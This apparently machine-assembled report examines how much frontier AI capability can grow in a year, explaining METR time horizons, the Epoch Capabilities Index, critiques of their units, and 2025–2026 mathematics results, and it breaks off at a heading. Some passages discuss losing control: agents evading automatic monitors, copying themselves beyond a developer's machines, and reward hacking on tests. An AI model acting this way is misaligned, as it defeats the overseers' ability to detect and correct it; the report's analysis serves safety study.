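# How much AI capabilities can grow in a year, and whether that growth could put AI systems beyond their developers' control

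## What the question means and how capability growth is measured

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train such models. The models write software, prove theorems and work as agents, meaning they take actions on a computer with little human guidance. The first question in this report is how much their capabilities can grow within a year. The second is whether that growth could shift power from a developer to the systems it builds, making those systems substantially harder for people to control. That also depends on what the developer does during the year.

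A year is a natural unit because training a model, testing it and making rules for it all take weeks or months. OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on around 25,000 chips, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and three runs of that length would fill most of a year. Measuring a single model takes one to two weeks or more, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a Berkeley research group that tests AI models. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. It has since moved the pretraining of its next flagship model, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a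 law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. If capabilities grow slowly, a three-month safety review still describes the model in use when the review ends, but if they grow fast, the developer may already have replaced that model.

### The balance of power

The balance of power between a developer and its systems depends on who would prevail if a system acted against its developer's wishes. The definition is deliberately hypothetical because a developer that would lose such a conflict could go a long time without an incident if its systems behaved well. It might not discover its position until one of them misbehaved.

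Whether a developer can keep control of an AI system depends largely on how capable the system is compared with the people and software that monitor it. The relevant skills are those that would matter in a conflict between them, such as finding security holes or writing code that hides its purpose. A developer can therefore keep up with a more capable system by improving its own tools quickly enough.

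A capable AI system can do little without access to anything outside itself. Access covers the passwords a system holds, the code it can edit, whether it can use the open internet, and whether it helps build its own successor. Anthropic has published figures on this last kind of access. Since August 2026, its Claude models have led 26% of the company's AI research and development and have had some part in more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

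The number and speed of AI agents matter because a developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. More than 30,000 research and engineering agents have run at once on Anthropic's internal platform. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than skilled humans on tasks they complete. People cannot read that much output as it is produced, so detecting misbehaviour depends largely on automatic monitors. In an analysis of over a billion agent decisions, Anthropic's monitors blocked about one in 47,000. That rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitors rarely catch them. This is a reason to also track the monitors' coverage, their latency (the delay before they react) and how often they escalate a case, as Infobae reports that Anthropic does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier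 labs* lists oversight of agents among the main things the public should be able to follow, along with the share of AI research that AI performs and how a company divides its computing power.

The last part is whether the developer can switch a system off, and whether it will. It could lose the ability if the system copied itself to machines outside the company. Its willingness depends on money and competition, because a company that runs its research through AI agents loses money and falls behind rivals each day they are off. Tech Trenches is sceptical even of a milder step, Anthropic's postponement of a training run, because nobody outside the company saw the original date and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume.

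A year of capability growth affects these parts unevenly, with the most direct effect on ability. Developers choose how much access a model gets and how many copies run, but a more useful model gives them reasons to increase both. A more able model may also be better at avoiding notice. Whether a developer keeps control therefore depends on all of its systems and safeguards, and no test of a single model can settle it. For this reason, METR (2025) planned to assess the risk of losing control for each company as a whole. The assessment should also include unreleased models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, warned against letting the gap between companies' internal models and those that someone has properly overseen grow without limit.

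### Level, rate and acceleration

AI capability has a level at any date, a rate at which the level rises, and sometimes an acceleration, which is a rise in the rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many tests, illustrates all three. In November 2025 the top level was 154 points, scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the record of top scores and found an acceleration in April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15.

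A system's current level of capability determines whether it could overcome its developers' control today. A high enough level would endanger that control even if all growth stopped, provided the system had the access to use its capabilities. Fast growth makes test results go out of date sooner and gives supervisors less time to catch up, but capability that starts low can grow quickly for years without threatening anyone.

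When capability growth accelerates, plans based on the earlier trend underestimate it. A developer that planned a year's safety work in April 2024 using the older trend would have expected 8 points of growth and seen 15. The mechanism for acceleration that people fear most is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. For this reason, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined research speed inside the company as well as finished models.

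### The time horizon and the ECI

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled human takes to complete it. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its hundred-odd software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

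A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and a model with that horizon still fails at some tasks a person could do in that time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks also have clear goals and results that a program can check, while most jobs are messier. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

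The ECI addresses a different difficulty. Most benchmarks, as researchers call standard tests for AI models, are useful for only a few years. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, although GPT-2 was much the better model. On an easy test two strong models can both come out near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined such tests into one scale, using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their method borrows from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The formula is

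expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α the benchmark's slope. This S-shaped function is the logistic curve. When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. A steep slope means that the score climbs quickly as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

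| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

For the last entry, 150 minus 145.4 is 4.6, and multiplying by 0.21 gives 0.966. Since e^(−0.966) is about 0.38, the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.38), or 72%. Epoch AI does the reverse, estimating capabilities from scores. A model that scored 72% on ARC-AGI would have an estimated capability about 4.5 points above the benchmark's difficulty, or close to 150. With many models and overlapping benchmarks, a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks and unreleased models.

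The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the differences C − D unchanged, and so every predicted score. Stretching the scale also leaves the predicted scores unchanged if the slopes shrink to match. Epoch AI fixes the numbers by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This puts GPT-5 20 points ahead, but it doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% better. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 2.65.

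### From doubling time to yearly growth

Researchers usually state the growth of time horizons as a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every T days doubles 365/T times in a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^(365/T). For a doubling time of seven months, the yearly factor is 2^(12/7), or about 3.3. For 130 days, it is 2^(365/130), or about 7. This difference compounds over time. A two-hour horizon that doubles every seven months reaches about 6.6 hours after one year and 21.5 hours after two, while one that doubles every 130 days reaches about 14 hours and then 98.

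A yearly growth factor f converts back to a doubling time of 12 × ln 2 / ln(f) months. Ho and colleagues estimated from their capability trend that time horizons grow 7.6-fold a year, which means they double about every four months.

They could make that estimate because the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with their capability score. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. A gain of 15 points in a year would then mean three doublings, or eightfold growth. Steady growth in the ECI can therefore represent the same progress as exponential growth in the time horizon.

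### The objection about units

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that neither of the two drawings is right, because no measure of AI capability has equal units. One more degree on a thermometer is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. A pupil who scores six out of ten on a mathematics exam is probably better at mathematics than one who scores four, but nobody would call the first pupil 50% better. To say how fast capability grows, or whether it accelerates, we need a scale like the thermometer's. Lewis argues that AI researchers only have scales like the exam's.

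Suppose the best time horizon is one hour now and doubles every year, to two, four and then eight hours. Progress is steady if measured in doublings, but if measured in hours it is twice as fast each year as the year before, because the yearly gain goes from one hour to two to four. The same models can therefore show steady or accelerating progress, depending on the scale.

Lewis shows that reading time horizons literally, in hours, gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If each minute counted equally, that single update was a larger advance than all previous progress in AI. But it was only about 1.3 doublings, compared with roughly nine from GPT-3.5, which had a horizon of around 30 seconds, to Opus 4.5. The measurement is also noisy. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*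 that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the model is clearly better than its predecessors, but it is unclear by how much. Lewis concedes that the example may be unfair and that the step looks much smaller on the 80% horizon. However, any exponential curve eventually produces comparisons like this.

The ECI's units seem evenly spaced, like a thermometer's. Epoch AI holds that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis argues that this even spacing comes from the formula. Under its logistic curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark of standard slope counts as one unit, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves fit the data about equally well and would space the models differently. This is only a small problem for the broad trend, as Lewis acknowledges.

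The larger problem is that the benchmarks change along with the models. Those released from 2024 on separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the reasoning models of that period were built to do well. The measured acceleration of 2024 may therefore come partly from the tests. METR's time horizon shows a similar break, but its tasks also change from short, simple software actions to longer tasks at about that point, so the two measures may share a distortion rather than confirm each other. Lewis rightly calls this explanation far from conclusive, since real acceleration would produce much the same pattern.

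Capability can also be measured by pretraining loss, or perplexity, which records how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes it as a common yardstick in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's published curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge leap to GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. On the ECI, by contrast, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are 26 points apart.

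Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the main reason for the mismatch is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Loss and the AECI can even rank models differently. In figures from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, GPT-4.5 has a lower, and therefore better, loss than OpenAI's o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scores 12 points lower on the AECI.

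Lewis still accepts that a model with higher scores across many tests is probably the better one, and that people can often tell large gaps from small ones even when they cannot quantify them. A reader commenting on the essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, pointed out that early temperature scales were also inconsistent with one another, and that engineers learned to work with imperfect measures by constantly checking what they could predict with them.

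Some comparisons of speed also don't depend on the scale used to measure capability. If one developer takes twelve months to get from the level of GPT-4 to that of GPT-5 and another takes six, the second is faster on every scale that keeps the models in the same order. Claims of acceleration usually do depend on the scale, because they compare progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with later progress between different levels of capability.

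Lewis advises arguing about specifics, and he regards economic indicators as the least bad summary of AI's general progress. These indicators have problems too. Another commenter noted that if Anthropic's revenue trend continued, the company would be as large as the rest of the world economy in about three years. For control, specific tests look more promising. A test can measure how often a given model gets a forbidden action past a given monitor, and the date on which that frequency first exceeds some limit is the same on any scale. But a developer must know what to test for. Pachocki writes in OpenAI's article that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, and the ones that have appeared below 0.8 include transformative skill in cybersecurity.

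## Industry-wide trends in capability, 2019 to 2026

METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's capability index are the two public records that follow frontier models from many developers over several years. METR's series starts with GPT-2, from 2019, and Epoch AI has extended its index back to December 2021. Growth on both measures sped up in 2024, around the time developers began releasing reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The rate of growth is less certain. METR's estimates imply that time horizons grow about threefold to seventeenfold a year, depending on the period and the tasks.

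### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. Its tasks came from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and a new set of very short software tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, not one long task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which every fix exposes a new problem.

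METR then works out how long each task takes a human. Its contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The contractors are new to the project, like a new hire, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long the work would take someone who knew it. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed while checking the task.

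METR next connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and returns the results. It adjusts this setup on a small, separate group of tasks so that trivial faults do not hide what the model can do. It then runs the model six independent times on every task, with limits on time and on how much text the model may produce in each run. A program scores the results. Models sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, so software and staff flag suspicious runs and several people review them before METR settles the scores.

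Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that the ECI uses, to the model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the t at which the chance of success is 80%, which occurs when β(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If β is 0.7, this t is about a quarter of h, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about four hours.

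To calculate the confidence interval, METR repeatedly redraws its task families, tasks and runs at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the horizon each time. The interval shows how much the estimate might have differed if METR had collected a different set of tasks of the same kind.

### From two seconds to more than a working day

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, corrected some of the existing ones and remeasured 14 models. The table gives the 50% horizons before and after these changes, with confidence intervals in brackets. The original estimates come from Epoch AI's copy of METR's data.

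| Model | Release | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | November 2019 | 2 seconds (0–8) | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds (4–15) | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes (2.5–9.7) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes (29–93) | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 91 minutes (46–163) | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes (67–271) | 214 minutes (117–480) |
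| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1.8–20 h) | 5 h 20 min (2.8–12 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | about 12 hours (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | | at least 16 hours |

GPT-2 and Opus 4.6 are about 14 doublings apart, so the upward direction is not in doubt even with intervals this wide. The wide intervals do make it hard to compare models of similar capability. Those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 overlap for most of their length, but this overstates the uncertainty about which is better, because both models were tested on the same tasks and an unlucky choice of tasks would have affected both.

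METR corrected the recent figures again in March 2026 after finding a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less (METR, 2026). Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 14.5 hours to about 12 (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). The table shows Opus 4.5's horizon before the correction, and the corrected figure is 293 minutes.

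### What the doubling times imply for one year

The next table converts METR's doubling times into growth per year. METR describes its original estimate, 196 days, as seven months.

| Models and tasks | Doubling time in days | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original suite | 196 (162–223) | 3.6-fold (3.1–4.8) |
| From 2023, original suite | 165 (129–211) | 4.6-fold (3.3–7.1) |
| From 2023, January 2026 suite | 131 (107–161) | 6.9-fold (4.8–10.6) |
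| From 2024, original suite | 109 | 10-fold |
| From 2024, January 2026 suite | 89 | 17-fold |

The row with 131 days is the most useful for planning because it uses the better set of tasks and leaves out the early models, whose slower growth is a poor guide to current training methods. Over the range of its interval, a 12-hour horizon would grow in a year to between 58 and 128 hours, or about one and a half to three weeks of full-time human work.

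The 89-day estimate is the most recent but also the weakest. It rests on less than two years of releases, METR gives no interval for it, and a couple of unusually good or bad models could change it substantially. *METR Time Horizons* puts the current pace at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers could quickly multiply the computing power they used for reinforcement learning while that stage of training was a small part of their total, but that once it takes up a sizeable share, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

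### Epoch AI's evidence of acceleration

Epoch AI found that the ECI's growth rate nearly doubled in April 2024, using data on 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Only 17 of those models set a new top score, and Epoch AI fitted the trend to those 17. It tested 5,000 possible dates for the change, fitted two joined line segments at each, and chose the date with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024.

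A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more freedom. Epoch AI therefore compared them using AIC and BIC, standard scores that penalise a model for each extra quantity it has to estimate. The bent line scored better on both. When Epoch AI randomly resampled the 17 points 2,000 times, the bent line scored better in 90% of the samples on AIC and in about 80% on BIC, the stricter score here.

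The size and date of the change are much less certain. The 90% interval for the later slope runs from 13 to 18 points a year, and growth may have sped up by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1. The change could have happened at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons and dated it to October 2024. It had not yet compared the bent line with a curve that steepens continuously, which would imply very different growth in later years.

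Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes that comparison on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a newer version of the machine-learning test. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which climbs to infinity at a finite date. One curve consists of two unconnected straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others.

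To choose among them, Epoch AI used cross-validation, which tests a curve on data that wasn't used to fit it. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured the error in the curve's predictions for the following six months. It then added the next release, refitted the curves and measured the error again, repeating this to the end of the data. It chose the curve with the lowest average error. Testing on later data helps because a flexible curve can fit random variation in the old data and then miss the next model's score by a wide margin.

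Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI does not commit to a growth rate. It also warns that "reasoning" is a loose label. Within the same few months, developers increased reinforcement learning, let models use more computation per answer, and trained them to write out their reasoning, and the data cannot separate the effects of these changes.

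WeirdML V2 was the exception, because a single straight line fit its scores best. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained for. Its data also include only about a year of models from before the change, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration. Still, the exception fits a pattern, since the three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

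Cross-validation imitates forecasting, but the curve that scored best depends partly on hindsight. It includes a line for reasoning models, which nobody could have drawn in early 2024 because OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, that September. A forecaster who extended the existing line in early 2024 would have been wrong within months. The study is good evidence that a change in training methods sped up the industry's progress. It does not show how to predict the next such change, or that AI systems caused this one by improving AI.

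The choice of growth curve matters much less for a one-year forecast than for a three-year one. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible curves to METR's results and finds that they describe the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. If time horizons double every 131 days, they grow 6.9-fold in one year and about 330-fold in three. If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they grow 8.6-fold in one year and about 145,000-fold in three. The one-year difference is well within the measurement error, so METR's data can support a rough forecast for next year without settling whether growth is accelerating.

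### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

Critics have found many faults in METR's chart, most of which concern the level of the horizons more than their growth. On a logarithmic scale, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, the correct horizons would be half of what METR reports, but they would still double every 131 days.

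ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty in the human completion times affects METR's results by carrying it through the whole calculation. METR treats each task's time as exactly known, even when it comes from one or two people, and leaves out the people who failed. Including the uncertainty widened the intervals for individual models by 14%. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that some people fail. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

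Errors that grow with task length could distort the slope more. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January 2026 suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Suppose its times for short tasks are right but its estimates for long ones are double the true values. Progress that appears to go from one-hour to eight-hour tasks, which is three doublings, would really go from one hour to four, which is two. Three doublings at 131 days each take 393 days, so the true doubling time would be about 196 days, the same as METR's original estimate for the whole period. METR's times for long tasks could also be too low. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them sooner than a typical professional. Long tasks would then look too short, and true growth would be faster than METR reports. Testing this requires data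 that METR has not published.

The choice of tasks has already changed the slope once. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and revised 53. This lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 by about 55% and Opus 4.5 by 11%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR regards the new suite as better and thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The revision is the clearest reason not to treat 6.9-fold annual growth as a precise figure, since a reasonable selection of tasks made a year earlier gave 4.6-fold. The regularization mistake had a much smaller effect on the slope. Even the full 20% is only a third of a doubling, and there were about eight doublings between GPT-4 and the models of early 2026.

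In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are too artificial for the chart to show anything of substance. A program scores them, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. Witkin also considers METR's human testers a small and biased sample. METR concedes much of the point about realism, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. But it has also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at very different levels, which would be hard to explain if the trend were peculiar to its software tasks. Agents' weaker performance on messy tasks would make the trend overstate the rate of progress only if the gap grew from year to year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal figures to argue that the gap between test tasks and real work is growing.

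### The 80% horizon

Success half the time is a low standard for most work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus makes this the main complaint against the excitement over Mythos Preview and adds that nobody has shown the trend for 95% or 99% success. Naam reads METR's chart as putting the model's time horizon at about four hours for 80% success, compared with at least 16 hours for 50%. That gap of two doublings equals about nine months of progress at the current pace.

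METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so the stricter standard makes progress look later but not slower. The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems because both horizons come from the same fitted curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, as METR (2026) acknowledges. Improvement on the very longest tasks can flatten that curve and lower a model's 80% horizon, even if the model hasn't become worse at anything. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts the error in the 80% figures at an order of magnitude. To measure 99% reliability, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

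Which percentage matters for control depends on what the system is trying to do. A system looking for a security hole may need to succeed only once, and a developer that runs thousands of copies gives it thousands of attempts, so even the 50% horizon could understate the danger. Hiding a long series of actions from a monitor requires the reliability that Marcus asks about, because a single slip can expose the whole effort.

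### The ceiling, and the newest figures

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, including many that the model fails. Timothy B. Lee points out that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little data to limit the upper end of its interval. The estimate is 2.4 times the lower end, five hours, but the upper end, 66 hours, is 5.5 times the estimate. Adding long tasks helps narrow the interval. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times.

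This ceiling makes the latest measurements less precise but has little effect on the earlier trend. METR published the 131-day estimate before it had measured Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, and the horizons of GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5 lie well inside the range the suite can measure. The ceiling does make it impossible to judge whether growth sped up again in early 2026. Lee notes that the apparent acceleration from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may be a statistical artefact. Marcus observes that Mythos Preview was not far off the existing trend on the ECI, a broader measure.

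When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Some forecasters now estimate missing horizons by converting index scores into hours. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used the AECI to estimate that the strongest available models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The conversion assumes that the earlier relation between scores and hours still holds for models that nobody has tested on tasks that long.

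METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, and some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 come out as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while those of a year earlier were clearly below it. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

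Epoch AI fitted its bent line to data up to December 2025, so later ECI scores are a check on it. The top score at that point was 154, and another year of growth would raise it to about 169 at the faster slope or about 162 at the slope from before 2024. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 less than a year later, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since moved to the top of the index, though neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when Hong (2026) tested them on the institute's own tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The faster growth that began in 2024 has therefore roughly continued on public models, with no sign of a second change as large.

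At five points per doubling, the 12-point gain from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-6 Astra corresponds to slightly more than fivefold growth in the time horizon, which is near the lower end of METR's interval for a full year. Progress was uneven across subjects. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's separate mathematics index, but scored 164 on its software engineering index, three points behind Fable 5.1.

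## Mathematics from mid-2025 to late 2026

In July 2025 several AI models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, solved the most famous open problem in mathematics, proving the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model. These sixteen months are the clearest public record of AI systems overtaking human experts, because a proof is either right or wrong and outsiders can check it.

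### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

The models of 2025 still failed the hardest of that year's six Olympiad problems, which need only school mathematics and some ingenuity. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) describes AI at the end of 2025 as better at mathematics than students but worse than professors. AI could also occasionally settle a minor question among the hundreds that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. As late as January 2026, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto judged that the hardest problems models could solve were at about contest level.

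The problems in the FrontierMath benchmark fall between contest problems and research in difficulty. Expert mathematicians wrote them for Epoch AI, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. A program marks the final answer, so a model does not have to supply a proof. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the top score was 2% at the start of 2025, before OpenAI's o3 raised it to 24%, and was 40.7% at the end of the year. By September 2026 it was 94%, according to a review of AI forecasts by Benjamin Todd.

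Tier 4 of FrontierMath is a separate set of about 50 exceptionally hard problems. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on it in autumn 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in early 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 97.6% in September 2026, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

Part of that rise came from changes to the test. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of all FrontierMath problems because they contained errors. Before then, a model that solved a faulty problem correctly could have been marked wrong. In Tier 4, the errors affected 19 of 50 problems. Even if GPT-5 Pro could not have scored on any of those 19, its six correct answers would be only about a fifth of the remaining 31, so the corrections explain little of the rise to 97.6%.

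OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use, along with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55% on the problems OpenAI had not seen and 25% on the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that OpenAI's access inflated the model's score.

The first prominent research result, on 20 May 2026, was an internal OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, reviewed the model's output. Marcus quotes him in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* as explaining that most people had believed the conjecture and tried to prove it, while the model patiently followed a path they had dismissed. In the same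 article, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that AI's best results were limited to a few well-suited areas, a view that held up within mathematics for about four months.

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. The proof shows that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they did about 100 years of continuous work between them. How much the agents relied on human work is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger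 proof that needs no outside force.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the company had given one internal model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution took about three hours of computing on average. The manuscripts fall into 372 families, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of the problems.

One of them made progress toward the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. The hypothesis states that all the zeros, apart from a known series at the negative even numbers, lie on one vertical line. OpenAI's model proved a weaker version, which excludes zeros from a strip of fixed width. Earlier mathematicians had excluded them only from a region that keeps narrowing higher up.

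Alpöge announced the full proof on 20 November, after about six weeks of work with Claude. According to an account quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge chose the starting idea and guided Claude to the right setting for it, and Claude then "far outpaced" its human partner.

### Ability and effort

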